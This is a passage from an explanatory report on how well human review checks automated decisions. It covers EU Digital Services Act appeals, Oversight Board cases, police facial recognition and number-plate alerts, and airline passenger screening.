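Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must deal with that body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. A court can force a platform to act, and users can sue at any stage, but few people will hire a lawyer over a deleted comment. Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, sued X after it made his account harder to find in 2023. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in 2024 that X had not given him proper reasons.

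### "Under the supervision of"

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This plainly forbids what Meta did in a case that the Oversight Board took up during the war in Gaza. Meta relied on a classifier's score both to remove a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and to reject the user's appeal, and no person looked at the video either time.

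The wording is much less clear about arrangements in which people do little of the work. Suppose a language model reads each complaint and recommends an answer. An employee who studies every post before replying obviously complies. One who approves 200 recommendations an hour takes part in every decision but has only 18 seconds for each. If she checks one case in a hundred, she is certainly supervising, but software alone decides the other 99.

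The DSA's preamble supports a stricter reading, since it calls for human review of complaints wherever a platform uses automation. But a preamble can only help interpret a law, not create duties. Griffin and Stallman doubt that a quick glance from an overworked moderator helps anyone, and argue for a "systemic approach" to the requirement. Article 20 also leaves open what makes staff "appropriately qualified", such as whether they must speak the language of the post.

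Platforms can't use scale to justify a lack of human review as easily for appeals as they can for first decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed to platforms against 165 million decisions in the law's first two years. At 30 seconds each, about 380 full-time reviewers could have read all of those appeals. Even at five minutes each, it would have taken about 3,800 reviewers across all the platforms. Covering every EU language would require more people, but companies of this size could afford them.

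### What a 30% reversal rate can and can't show

Platforms reversed 30% of those 165 million decisions, or almost 50 million. Appeals therefore correct many decisions, and anyone who thinks a post or account was wrongly taken down has good reason to appeal.

But the 30% overturn rate covers only the decisions users chose to appeal, so it is not the error rate of moderation as a whole. Two invented platforms illustrate how little the overturn rate reveals about the error rate. Each removes a million posts, and its reviewers restore 80% of the appealed posts that were wrongly removed and 5% of those that were rightly removed.

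| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Appeals about wrongly removed posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals about rightly removed posts | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Posts restored | 8,960 | 8,960 |
| Overturn rate | 31% | 31% |
| Wrongly removed posts that stay down | 32,000 | 192,000 |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes as Platform A, but their overturn rates are identical because only 5% of Platform B's wronged users appeal, compared with 25% of Platform A's. Those who don't appeal might not understand the notice, or might have given up on appeals after an earlier refusal. A platform could even lower its overturn rate by carelessly rejecting more valid appeals.

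The reversals also come from the platforms, which decide both the original case and the appeal. Outside bodies are more independent but review far fewer cases. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. By comparison, platforms rejected about 115 million appeals over the two years.

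### Who goes to Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It asks the platform for the disputed post and judges whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions in them for human rights reasons. It therefore offers little help to someone who thinks the rule itself is unfair. This limit matters because, by the Commission's count, platforms enforced their own terms in 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, rather than acting on reports of illegal content.

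The centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Most of these cases were about posts that a platform had left up, so the 59% figure does not prove that platforms delete too much.

| Complaint | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled | Decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left a post up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
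| The platform removed a post | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| The platform suspended an account | under 150 | 35% | roughly 5,000 |

Campaigners brought many of the complaints about posts left up. Three organisations that work against hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, over a third of the total. They look for posts that break the rules and presumably send the clearest examples, which helps explain why the centre agreed with them 68% of the time. It agreed with digiQ, the Slovak group, 84% of the time. Most of digiQ's cases involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. These cases are good evidence of a gap in Slovak-language moderation, but they can't show how large it is.

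The centre's funding could also affect the results. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that the centre started with a one-time grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board and now charges platforms a fee for each case. The fee gives the centre some reason to attract complainants, though it upheld the platform's decision 1,193 times.

Platforms can ignore outside bodies' decisions, so winning an appeal often changes nothing. The Commission nonetheless describes the moderation decisions that these bodies overturned as "restoring content and accounts". The centre doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms comply. It has made more than 1,000 decisions in cases from the three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. Some individual users have done better. A Czech photographer complained in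 December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

A remedy that takes three months is fine for a photograph but too late for a post about next week's election. The centre took an average of 65 days to reach a decision.

### 14,000 requests about suspended accounts

Outside review has done least for people who lost their accounts. Individual users sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions. A little over 5,000 were within its scope, and it decided fewer than 150 of those after seeing the content.

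The centre normally asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post, or send only the short description on the user's profile. They also sometimes claim that the DSA doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing material that may break the rules. The centre says this claim is wrong. More than 4,600 of the eligible disputes were about Facebook and Instagram.

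If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It did this 7,378 times across all types of dispute. A default shows that the platform failed to cooperate, not that it was wrong about the post or the account. Adding defaults to the cases the centre reviewed would produce a badly misleading success rate of 88% for users.

The 35% overturn rate for accounts isn't reliable either, because platforms effectively choose which suspensions the centre can examine, and they may find it easier to send evidence that supports them. Failing to send evidence doesn't prove that a platform has something to hide, since it may just keep poor records, but a platform with poor records could hardly give the user a proper internal appeal.

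Some people can't get even a default decision, because the centre doesn't take disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. This excludes some of the worst wrongful bans that users have reported, including bans based on false accusations of sharing images of child abuse.

### The Oversight Board's first case on a permanent ban

The Oversight Board's rules do not let users appeal to it about a disabled account. The Board ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, but it did not decide a case on a permanent ban until June 2026, after Meta referred one to it. That decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it.

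The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta had reached it. Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly. It acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, which someone without contacts there could not have done. Its first review removed a post that called her a "whore", and only the second dealt with the threats.

The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the man who ran the account, because earlier penalties might have made him stop. Meta had restricted his account ten times, but only by preventing him from broadcasting live. Instagram does not temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules, so it has little between that mild penalty and a permanent ban. Meta's published rules don't help users much, because one page says that a 30-day restriction on creating content can follow five strikes and another says ten.

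More than 750 people submitted comments that met the Board's terms. Many said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation even though they had never posted anything like it. Others said Meta had refused their appeals within moments. Meta says people still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, which is hard to reconcile with almost instant refusals. However, the commenters could not see who or what had refused them, and people who write to the Board are unlikely to be typical.

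Under the Board's principles, Meta and other platforms should explain which violations lead to an immediate ban and which add up over time. A banned user should still be able to see the reasons, including what part automation or a government request played, and to answer in writing. The Board also wants platforms to publish figures on account bans and to warn one another about users who make credible threats.

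The Board's most important principle for automated moderation is that an appeal is not effective if the company runs "the same decision through the same automated process". The Board would allow better AI to help with appeals if the AI considers what the user has written, but it wants human reviewers to have priority in borderline cases, particularly where one violation is enough for a ban. This is weaker than requiring a person to decide every appeal.

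Meta had promised on its page about the case, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), to carry out the Board's decision. But the decision left the ban in place, and the Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, so Meta had very little to carry out. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* found it unclear whether the company would change its policies. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

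The problem persisted in October. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that the Board criticised Meta for removing activists' accounts before the American midterm elections. Meta had just apologised for temporarily deactivating "No Kings", an Instagram account named after protests against President Trump. It apologised two days after the deactivation and blamed automated systems that react to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. A famous account can get a quick response like this without a working appeals process, but an English teacher or a small shop usually can't.

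### A box to explain yourself

An appeal is also weak if the user can't say why the decision was wrong. Meta followed the Oversight Board's suggestion to let people choose a reason from a short list when they appealed against hate speech removals. It received more than seven million such appeals in February 2024, and eight in ten of those users gave a reason. A third of them said the post was a joke, and a fifth said they were raising awareness.

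In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the DSA by not letting users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, users did not seem able to explain their case or provide supporting evidence when they appealed. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already improved its appeals.

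Meta and the European Commission settled this part of the case on 30 November 2026. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* explains that Meta offered changes, the Commission made them legally binding, and the company has four months to introduce them. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the appeal form will gain a text box and let users attach up to three files. People reporting illegal content will reach the right form within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20.

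Meta has avoided a fine on these points but could face one if it breaks the commitments, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. The Commission is still investigating other matters, including deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content.

The text box is an improvement. A shopkeeper could attach a supplier's invoice to show that the handbags in her photographs are genuine. But the changes described so far don't address who reads what users send, so they don't settle what supervision by qualified staff means. They also came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened its case in April 2024.

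### The Colombian police cartoon

An appeal can succeed without fixing what caused the mistake. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, showing three officers beating someone on the ground. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that Meta removed it 16 months later, when only three people had seen it.

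Meta had wrongly added the image to a "bank" of material connected with criminal organisations. Its software can remove every post that matches an image in such a bank, even if the post is years old. Meta blamed a human reviewer for the entry, but it also said that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank. Either that requirement was not met or both reviewers made the same mistake.

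The software then repeated the mistake on every copy it found. Meta would not let the Board publish the number of removals, but 215 users appealed and 210 won. This overturn rate is much more informative than one for a whole platform because all the appeals concerned the same picture. If the picture was acceptable in 210 posts, it was almost certainly acceptable in the others, including those whose owners never appealed.

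Each successful appeal restored one post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. Meta's systems detected the pattern and alerted its engineers around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's post. A month later, when the Board asked about the case, nobody had taken the cartoon out.

Human reviewers corrected the error for nearly everyone who appealed, but not for the user who took the case to the Board. The reviewer of that user's appeal upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against inciting violence, and Meta later admitted that this was also wrong. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the related penalties only after the case reached the Board.

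A fairly simple remedy is to make the system stop acting on an image after a handful of successful appeals, until someone has checked the original entry. Meta described such a tool, which it called an "appeals circuit breaker", in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, its response to the Board, last updated in June 2023. Meta expected more of the teams that run its banks to adopt the tool. Some established banks already picked out images with high appeal rates for possible review within 48 hours.

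The same idea would work for classifiers, though less easily. A classifier that misclassifies posts in an Arabic dialect will make mistakes on thousands of different posts, which are harder to group together than copies of one cartoon. Someone would have to examine the successful appeals together, as Douek proposes, and notice what the posts had in common.

The Board also asked Meta to publish how often it puts harmless material in its banks, broken down by rule. Meta refused, saying the figures would not give an accurate picture because a later step in its system may catch an earlier mistake. In the cartoon case, the later steps were the appeals and the alert.

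## What police do with facial recognition matches and number-plate alerts

An appeal comes too late to prevent a stop or an arrest, so the most important check is the one an officer makes before acting on an alert.

When police arrest the wrong person after a facial recognition match, three things have usually failed. The software picked someone who only looked like the suspect, a reviewer accepted the match, and the force's procedure let officers act on it without other evidence. Better software reduces wrong matches, and more time and training may help reviewers, but neither does much to protect someone who closely resembles the suspect. That person depends on a rule requiring police to have other evidence before making an arrest.

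### Six trials in London

Fussey and Murray (2019), a sociologist and a lawyer, watched six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The trials ran from June 2018 to February 2019, too long ago to show how well today's software performs, but the report is still the most detailed public account of what British officers do when an alert arrives.

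The system produced 42 alerts that police could have acted on. Officers rejected 16 of them and accepted 26. They stopped 22 of the people flagged in the accepted alerts and lost the other four in the crowd. Of the 22 people stopped, 14 turned out to be the wrong person and eight the right one.

| Place (two trials each) | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
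|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Only eight of the 42 matches, or 19%, were verifiably correct. The true figure could be higher, because nobody checked the identities of people whose matches officers rejected. In Soho, one officer was about to reject a match because of an age difference, but a colleague had already run out of the van. The colleague stopped the man and found he was wanted.

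In Stratford, officers accepted every alert and were wrong every time. They first rejected one almost halfway through the third trial, when the system matched a passer-by to a much older woman. After that, they became more confident about rejecting alerts. Their briefings had not helped. Officers heard that an alert was never enough to confirm someone's identity, but at one briefing they also heard that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

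Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Operators in the van sometimes radioed a description to officers in the street while still deciding whether the match was any good. Officers tried to stop the person every time, even if the operators ended up rejecting the match. At the last trial, police adopted a policy of intervening whenever the people in the van disagreed.

In Romford, officers in the street also had phones that showed them the matches. Police intended this as a second check, but officers with phones never refused a stop that officers in the van had approved, and they frequently overruled a decision to leave someone alone. They made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times, and three of those people had been misidentified. Their phones also listed faces that scored below the system's threshold of 0.55. A second reviewer protects people only if both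 reviewers have to agree, as the EU AI Act's two-person rule requires, but in Romford either reviewer could start a stop.

The operators also had very little time. In Stratford, officers stood under the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a person who triggered an alert reached them within seconds. Placing the officers further away would have given the operators longer to look but let more people disappear into the crowd. Fussey and Murray thought that the police should accept that drawback.

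Even a correct match could lead police to stop someone they no longer wanted. One of the eight people correctly identified was a man in Romford, whom police stopped because the watchlist was out of date. The courts had already dealt with his case.

### What London's figures look like now

According to the Metropolitan Police's latest annual report, the force scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, producing 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. The force's announcement, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), reports 962 arrests. South West Londoner reports that the share of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The force had not published its next annual report by early November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

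Officers' checks don't explain much of this improvement, because an alert counts as false whether or not an officer spots the mistake. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers spoke briefly to six of the 10 people and did not stop the other four. Officers may have rejected those four alerts or failed to reach the people in time. None of the false alerts led to an arrest, so asking questions seems to have caught the other six mistakes, as it did in Western Australia.

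In the 2018–19 trials, officers mostly had to work out whether an alert was correct. Alerts are now nearly always correct, but more than half of the correct ones do not lead to an arrest. Much of the officer's job is therefore to find out whether the person is still wanted and whether they are obeying a court order, and then to decide whether to let them go.

Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If 40% of the people walking past had been Black, chance would produce eight or more Black people among the 10 only about once in 80 times. The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart. But software that could tell all faces apart equally well could also produce this pattern if Black people made up a larger share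 of the watchlist than of the crowd, because a Black passer-by would then have more lookalikes on the list.

Results depend heavily on who walks past the cameras, as two recent deployments illustrate. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the Metropolitan Police says more than 470,000 people passed its fixed cameras in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026. Officers made 173 arrests, and there was one false alert. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false. That trial cost more than £320,000, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

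The facial recognition systems in Croydon and on the railway each made about one false alert for every half a million faces. The only alert on the railway was wrong, but police in Croydon found many people they were looking for, so an officer there had good reason to trust an alert.

### How an alert changes what an officer sees

When a camera identifies a wanted man before an officer does, the officer starts from the system's suggestion rather than their own judgement. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes research by Pete Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes (2021), who argue that the technology has a "framing and priming role" in how officers come to suspect someone. Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment is consistent with this, since people accepted more false matches after seeing a "same person" label. But Fussey and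 his co-authors studied real police work, where they couldn't compare the same encounter with and without an alert, so they can't say how large the effect is.

Officers may give an alert more weight than the law does. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in 2025 that an alert alone does not amount to the "reasonable suspicion" that British police need to detain someone, so a person who triggers an alert may refuse to give a name. But in Romford, officers could arrest people who refused to give fingerprints and take them to a police station for further identity checks, and officers at London Bridge threatened Shaun Thompson with arrest for refusing to give his.

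The cameras also affected whom officers suspected when there was no alert. At the first Romford trial, only two of the eight arrests followed alerts from the van. An officer noticed one man hiding his face as he passed the cameras, scanned him with a phone and found he was wanted for a serious offence. Two other people read the signs and ran down a side street. Officers chased and searched them, then arrested them for drug offences. Another man covered his face, argued with officers and received a £90 fine for a public order offence.

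At an earlier trial, police told their officers that avoiding the cameras was not suspicious in itself. At the later Romford trial, officers could decide for themselves whether it was, and so many of them were busy with arrests that the trial ended early. Such suspicions were sometimes correct, as with the man who was wanted for a serious offence. But people have little choice about being scanned if avoiding the cameras can get them stopped.

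Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee in 2021 that police should monitor how often officers disagree with the software, and in what circumstances. This would be inexpensive and very useful. An officer who accepts 200 alerts in a row may have checked all of them carefully or none of them. Recording how long each decision took, why officers rejected an alert and whether each decision turned out to be right would help a force tell the difference.

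### When investigators take a match for evidence

After a retrospective facial recognition search, police may not meet the suspect until they arrive to make an arrest, whereas an officer in the street can at least question the person on the spot. British police make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The operator who runs the search passes any match to an investigator, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

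The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, found in November 2026 that investigators do not always corroborate facial recognition matches. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", according to the report as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

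A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the misunderstanding is common. About a third of the officers surveyed wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 779 people answered, 13% of those eligible, so the figures for all users could be rather different. But the respondents were users of the national police database, and investigators who only receive the results may well know less.

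The inspectorate found that searches can identify suspects in seconds and reduce the need to publish people's pictures in appeals for information, and it did not conclude that police should stop using them. However, forces generally couldn't show that the technology had improved their performance. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or about 2%. A low rate is acceptable because a search takes little work and many offenders are not in the database, but it means that an operator usually has to conclude that none of the faces on the screen is the right one, a task that the passport officers White and colleagues tested did badly.

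The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that searches the national database and found that it was more likely to return false matches for some groups. In December 2025, the Guardian reported the rates at one of the lower thresholds. When the right person was not in the database, the system returned someone in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. In 1,000 such searches, operators would therefore have to reject a wrong match about 99 times for Black women and less than once for white people.

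The Home Office knew this and relied on human checks to deal with it. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says policing was confident that training and established procedures protected the public from the bias. The inspectorate's findings make that confidence hard to justify. If an investigator treats a match as proof, human checks no longer protect the people the software most often misidentifies. The inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had caused any wrongful arrests, and forces' poor records make it unlikely that anyone could.

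Police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, over a burglary in a town he had never visited. Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours. Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, told The Guardian that its officers had also compared the pictures and thought he matched. Both judgements relied on the same resemblance in the same footage, so the officers' comparison could not corroborate the software's result, though they may have believed it did. Corroboration would have had to come from other evidence, such as a witness, a fingerprint or a phone record.

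Supervisors should notice when investigators skip these enquiries, but many forces hardly look. The national rules require each force to audit 1% of its searches. LBC gives the results for the 43 forces in England and Wales:

- Two audited the correct number.
- Ten audited more than they had to.
- Seven had not appointed an auditor.
- Two had auditors who could not get into the database.
- Twenty-two sent incomplete information or none.

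The data regulator found similar weaknesses in London. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the regulator made 29 recommendations after auditing the Metropolitan Police and labelled three urgent. All three concerned retrospective searches, which get far less public attention than cameras in the street.

The inspectorate wants every force to have a policy on these searches by mid-2027 and mandatory training by the end of that year. The Home Office also plans to replace the algorithm with one from Idemia, a French company, which performed much better in the laboratory's tests. This should produce fewer wrong matches, but investigators will still need training to understand what a match means.

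### Two arrests in Detroit

By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans wrongly arrested after facial recognition matches, and journalists have reported more since. There is no official count, so the number of unreported cases is unknown. The newspaper also examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

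The best-documented case is the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, which Ben Green discusses. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop. The following March, an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched millions of photographs for a face like the one in the shop's security video. The results included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. It was not the closest match, but the examiner sent it to Detroit police as a lead. The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

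A detective then put the photograph in a lineup of six pictures and showed them to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She chose Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

The contractor's choice only repeated the same comparison, made this time by someone with no training, but Detroit police could call it a second piece of evidence. The written warning was clear, but it failed because nothing in the department's procedure stopped a detective from turning the match into an identification this way. Nobody asked Williams where he had been on the day of the theft until after the arrest.

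Porcha Woodruff's case is more troubling because the witness had met the offender. In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that he had been robbed and his car stolen after he spent time with a woman. A woman later returned his phone to a petrol station, where a camera filmed her. Police ran a facial recognition search on her face and got a match to Woodruff's 2015 police photograph. They put that photograph in a lineup, although her current driving licence had a newer one, and the victim picked her out.

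Officers came to arrest Woodruff in February as she was getting her children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not said that the woman with the robber was pregnant. Police held her for 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

A lineup is meant to test a suspicion that came from somewhere else, such as a fingerprint or a tip. If the suspicion came from facial recognition, the software has already searched a huge collection of photographs for the face most like the offender's, so a victim will find that face more familiar than the other five in the lineup. An honest witness can therefore make a wrong match look much stronger than it is. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The New York Times that combining facial recognition with a lineup in this way was circular and dangerous.

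### What Detroit now requires

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a result followed by a lineup. Before putting the person in a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence linking them to the crime.

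The agreement also requires officers to learn about the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department had to review every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

The rule about lineups is the most important part. Banning arrests based "solely" on a match would have achieved little by itself, because the detectives in both cases also had a witness's identification. The new rule doesn't depend on anyone being good at comparing faces, because even an officer who is convinced by the match has to find evidence that doesn't come from the suspect's appearance, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or the stolen goods.

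Requiring evidence beyond a facial recognition match will sometimes delay the arrest of a guilty person, and police might never find any against a thief who left only a picture. But without other evidence, police have no good way of telling the thief from someone who looks like him.

The settlement binds only Detroit. In April 2025 police in New York arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to the Detroit plaintiff, on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman. Facial recognition had suggested him as a match, and the woman had then picked him out of a lineup. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that his phone's location put him about 12 miles away.

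### Number plates and drawn guns

Police have drawn guns on innocent drivers because nobody checked the number plate. Checking a plate should be much easier than checking a face, since any officer who can see the plate can read it.

One night in March 2009, a number-plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7, which gave the number of a stolen vehicle. The officer in the car couldn't make out the plate in the dark, blurry picture, so he radioed the number and a description of her car, a Lexus. The dispatcher confirmed that a vehicle with that number was stolen, but it was a GMC truck. A sergeant then saw the Lexus, assumed that his colleague had checked the plate, and organised a stop without reading it himself, even though he had been right behind her at a red light.

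Several officers pointed guns at Green, made her kneel and handcuffed her. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful, and the city later paid her $495,000. Two officers and a dispatcher had handled the alert, but none of them compared the number on the stolen vehicle list with the number on the car. Each checked something different or relied on somebody else.

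The same mistake still happens with newer equipment. In July 2023 police in Española, New Mexico, held a 21-year-old woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint after a camera read a 2 on their plate as a 7. Because few cars are stolen, misreads can make up a large share of alerts. In a trial in Vallejo, California, 37% of hits from fixed readers were misreads, according to a 2018 report in *Police Chief* magazine.

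Police can stop the wrong vehicle even when a number plate is read correctly. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, out of an SUV at gunpoint and made them lie face down in a car park. Gilliam's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Comparing the state and vehicle type would have shown the officers the mistake. Aurora agreed to a $1.9 million settlement in 2024.

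Most people could catch these mistakes without special skill, so the experiments on face matching don't explain them. The officers could have done a simple check, but they lacked a rule, or the habit, that would have made them do it before drawing their guns. A good procedure would require one named officer to read the plate, compare the state and vehicle, and confirm with a dispatcher that the car is still listed as stolen. If it is too dark to read the plate, police can follow the car until they can read it. They could also treat an unconfirmed alert as a reason to look more closely rather than to point a gun.

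### The immigration officers' app

US immigration officers have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints. The news site 404 Media revealed it in June 2025. An officer photographs someone in the street, and the app searches government photos, including those that border officials take of travellers. It can return the person's name, date of birth, nationality and information about their immigration status.

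According to a government document that 404 Media later obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens. Unlike a British watchlist camera, the app is used on someone an officer has chosen. Officers may choose people because of how they look or speak, and software can't correct any bias in that choice.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had described a match in its facial recognition app as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. By his account, an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship after a match, including a birth certificate. ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, says the app is lawful and uses a deliberately high matching threshold.

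A high match threshold cannot correct an out-of-date immigration record. Detroit police must look for evidence beyond the match, but if Thompson's account is right, ICE lets its officers disregard such evidence even when the person presents it.

Institutional oversight has also lagged behind use. According to the department's list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, ICE officers had been using the app since May 2025, while ICE was still assessing the app's effects and planning how to monitor it.

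Illinois and Chicago sued the department that month over its immigration operations, including its use of the app. They say in their complaint that officers had already used it in the field more than 100,000 times. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 scans would mean wrong results for about 100 people. The number detained would then depend on whether officers listened to what those people said.

In January 2026, 404 Media reported on testimony in an Oregon lawsuit over immigration arrests without warrants. An officer had scanned a detained woman twice with a facial recognition app, which returned two different names. At least one was wrong, and this came to light only because the officer scanned her again, which an officer who treats the first match as definitive has no reason to do.

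## Human checks on passenger screening and road cameras

Officers who act on an alert in the street may have only seconds to check it. Officials who screen airline passengers or photographs of drivers usually have longer, because they can work before the passenger lands or after the driver has left. They also routinely check every match, which makes it possible to count how many they reject.

### Airline bookings

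When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record, or PNR. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a national office, called a passenger information unit, for flights into and out of the EU. The directive lists 19 types of data, including the passenger's itinerary, payment details, seat number and baggage. The CJEU (2022), the EU's highest court, examined the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group.

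The unit's software screens passengers in two ways. It compares each record with databases, such as lists of wanted people and stolen passports. It also tests the record against criteria that officials have set in advance, which can pick out someone the police have never heard of. For example, a criterion meant to find drug couriers might be a one-way ticket, bought in cash the day before departure, for a passenger with no luggage. (This one is invented.)

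Both methods flag many innocent people. A record includes a date of birth only if the airline collected one, so a traveller may be flagged just for having the same name as a wanted man. Buying a one-way ticket at the last minute can also lead to a flag, though many people do so because a relative is ill.

For this reason, an official must review every match before the unit passes it to the police. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that the directive describes this as individual review "by non-automated means". Belgian law gives the unit 24 hours to do the review.

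The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of every six passengers flagged by the software were false matches. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court concluded that the suitability of the whole system essentially depends on this review working properly.

When 500 of 600 matches are wrong, even a mediocre reviewer is useful. One who rejected 60% of the wrong matches and 5% of the correct ones would clear 300 innocent passengers and wrongly reject only five correct matches.

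However, the five-in-six figure is based on the reviewers' own decisions, so it doesn't measure how often they were right. They may have cleared some people the police were looking for, and some of those they passed on were probably innocent.

The directive also lets a unit keep a record of a rejected match for as long as it keeps the passenger's data, to avoid repeating the mistake. This helps people with common names who fly often.

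### What the court demands of reviewers

The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that countries must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match is valid. Reviewers must check whether the passenger may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated screening discriminates. If they find no reasonable grounds for suspicion, they must not pass the match on. They must also document their reviews so that others can check them.

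If the police receive a match, they should give the reviewer's conclusion more weight than the software's. The passenger must be able to learn enough about what happened to decide whether to go to court.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention, partly because the directive requires officials to set the criteria in advance. Another reason was that it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged a particular passenger, which would make the result hard for a reviewer to check or for the passenger to challenge.

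It is less clear whether a unit could use a machine learning model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. Such a model would not change its own criteria, but it could be just as hard to explain.

### ETIAS

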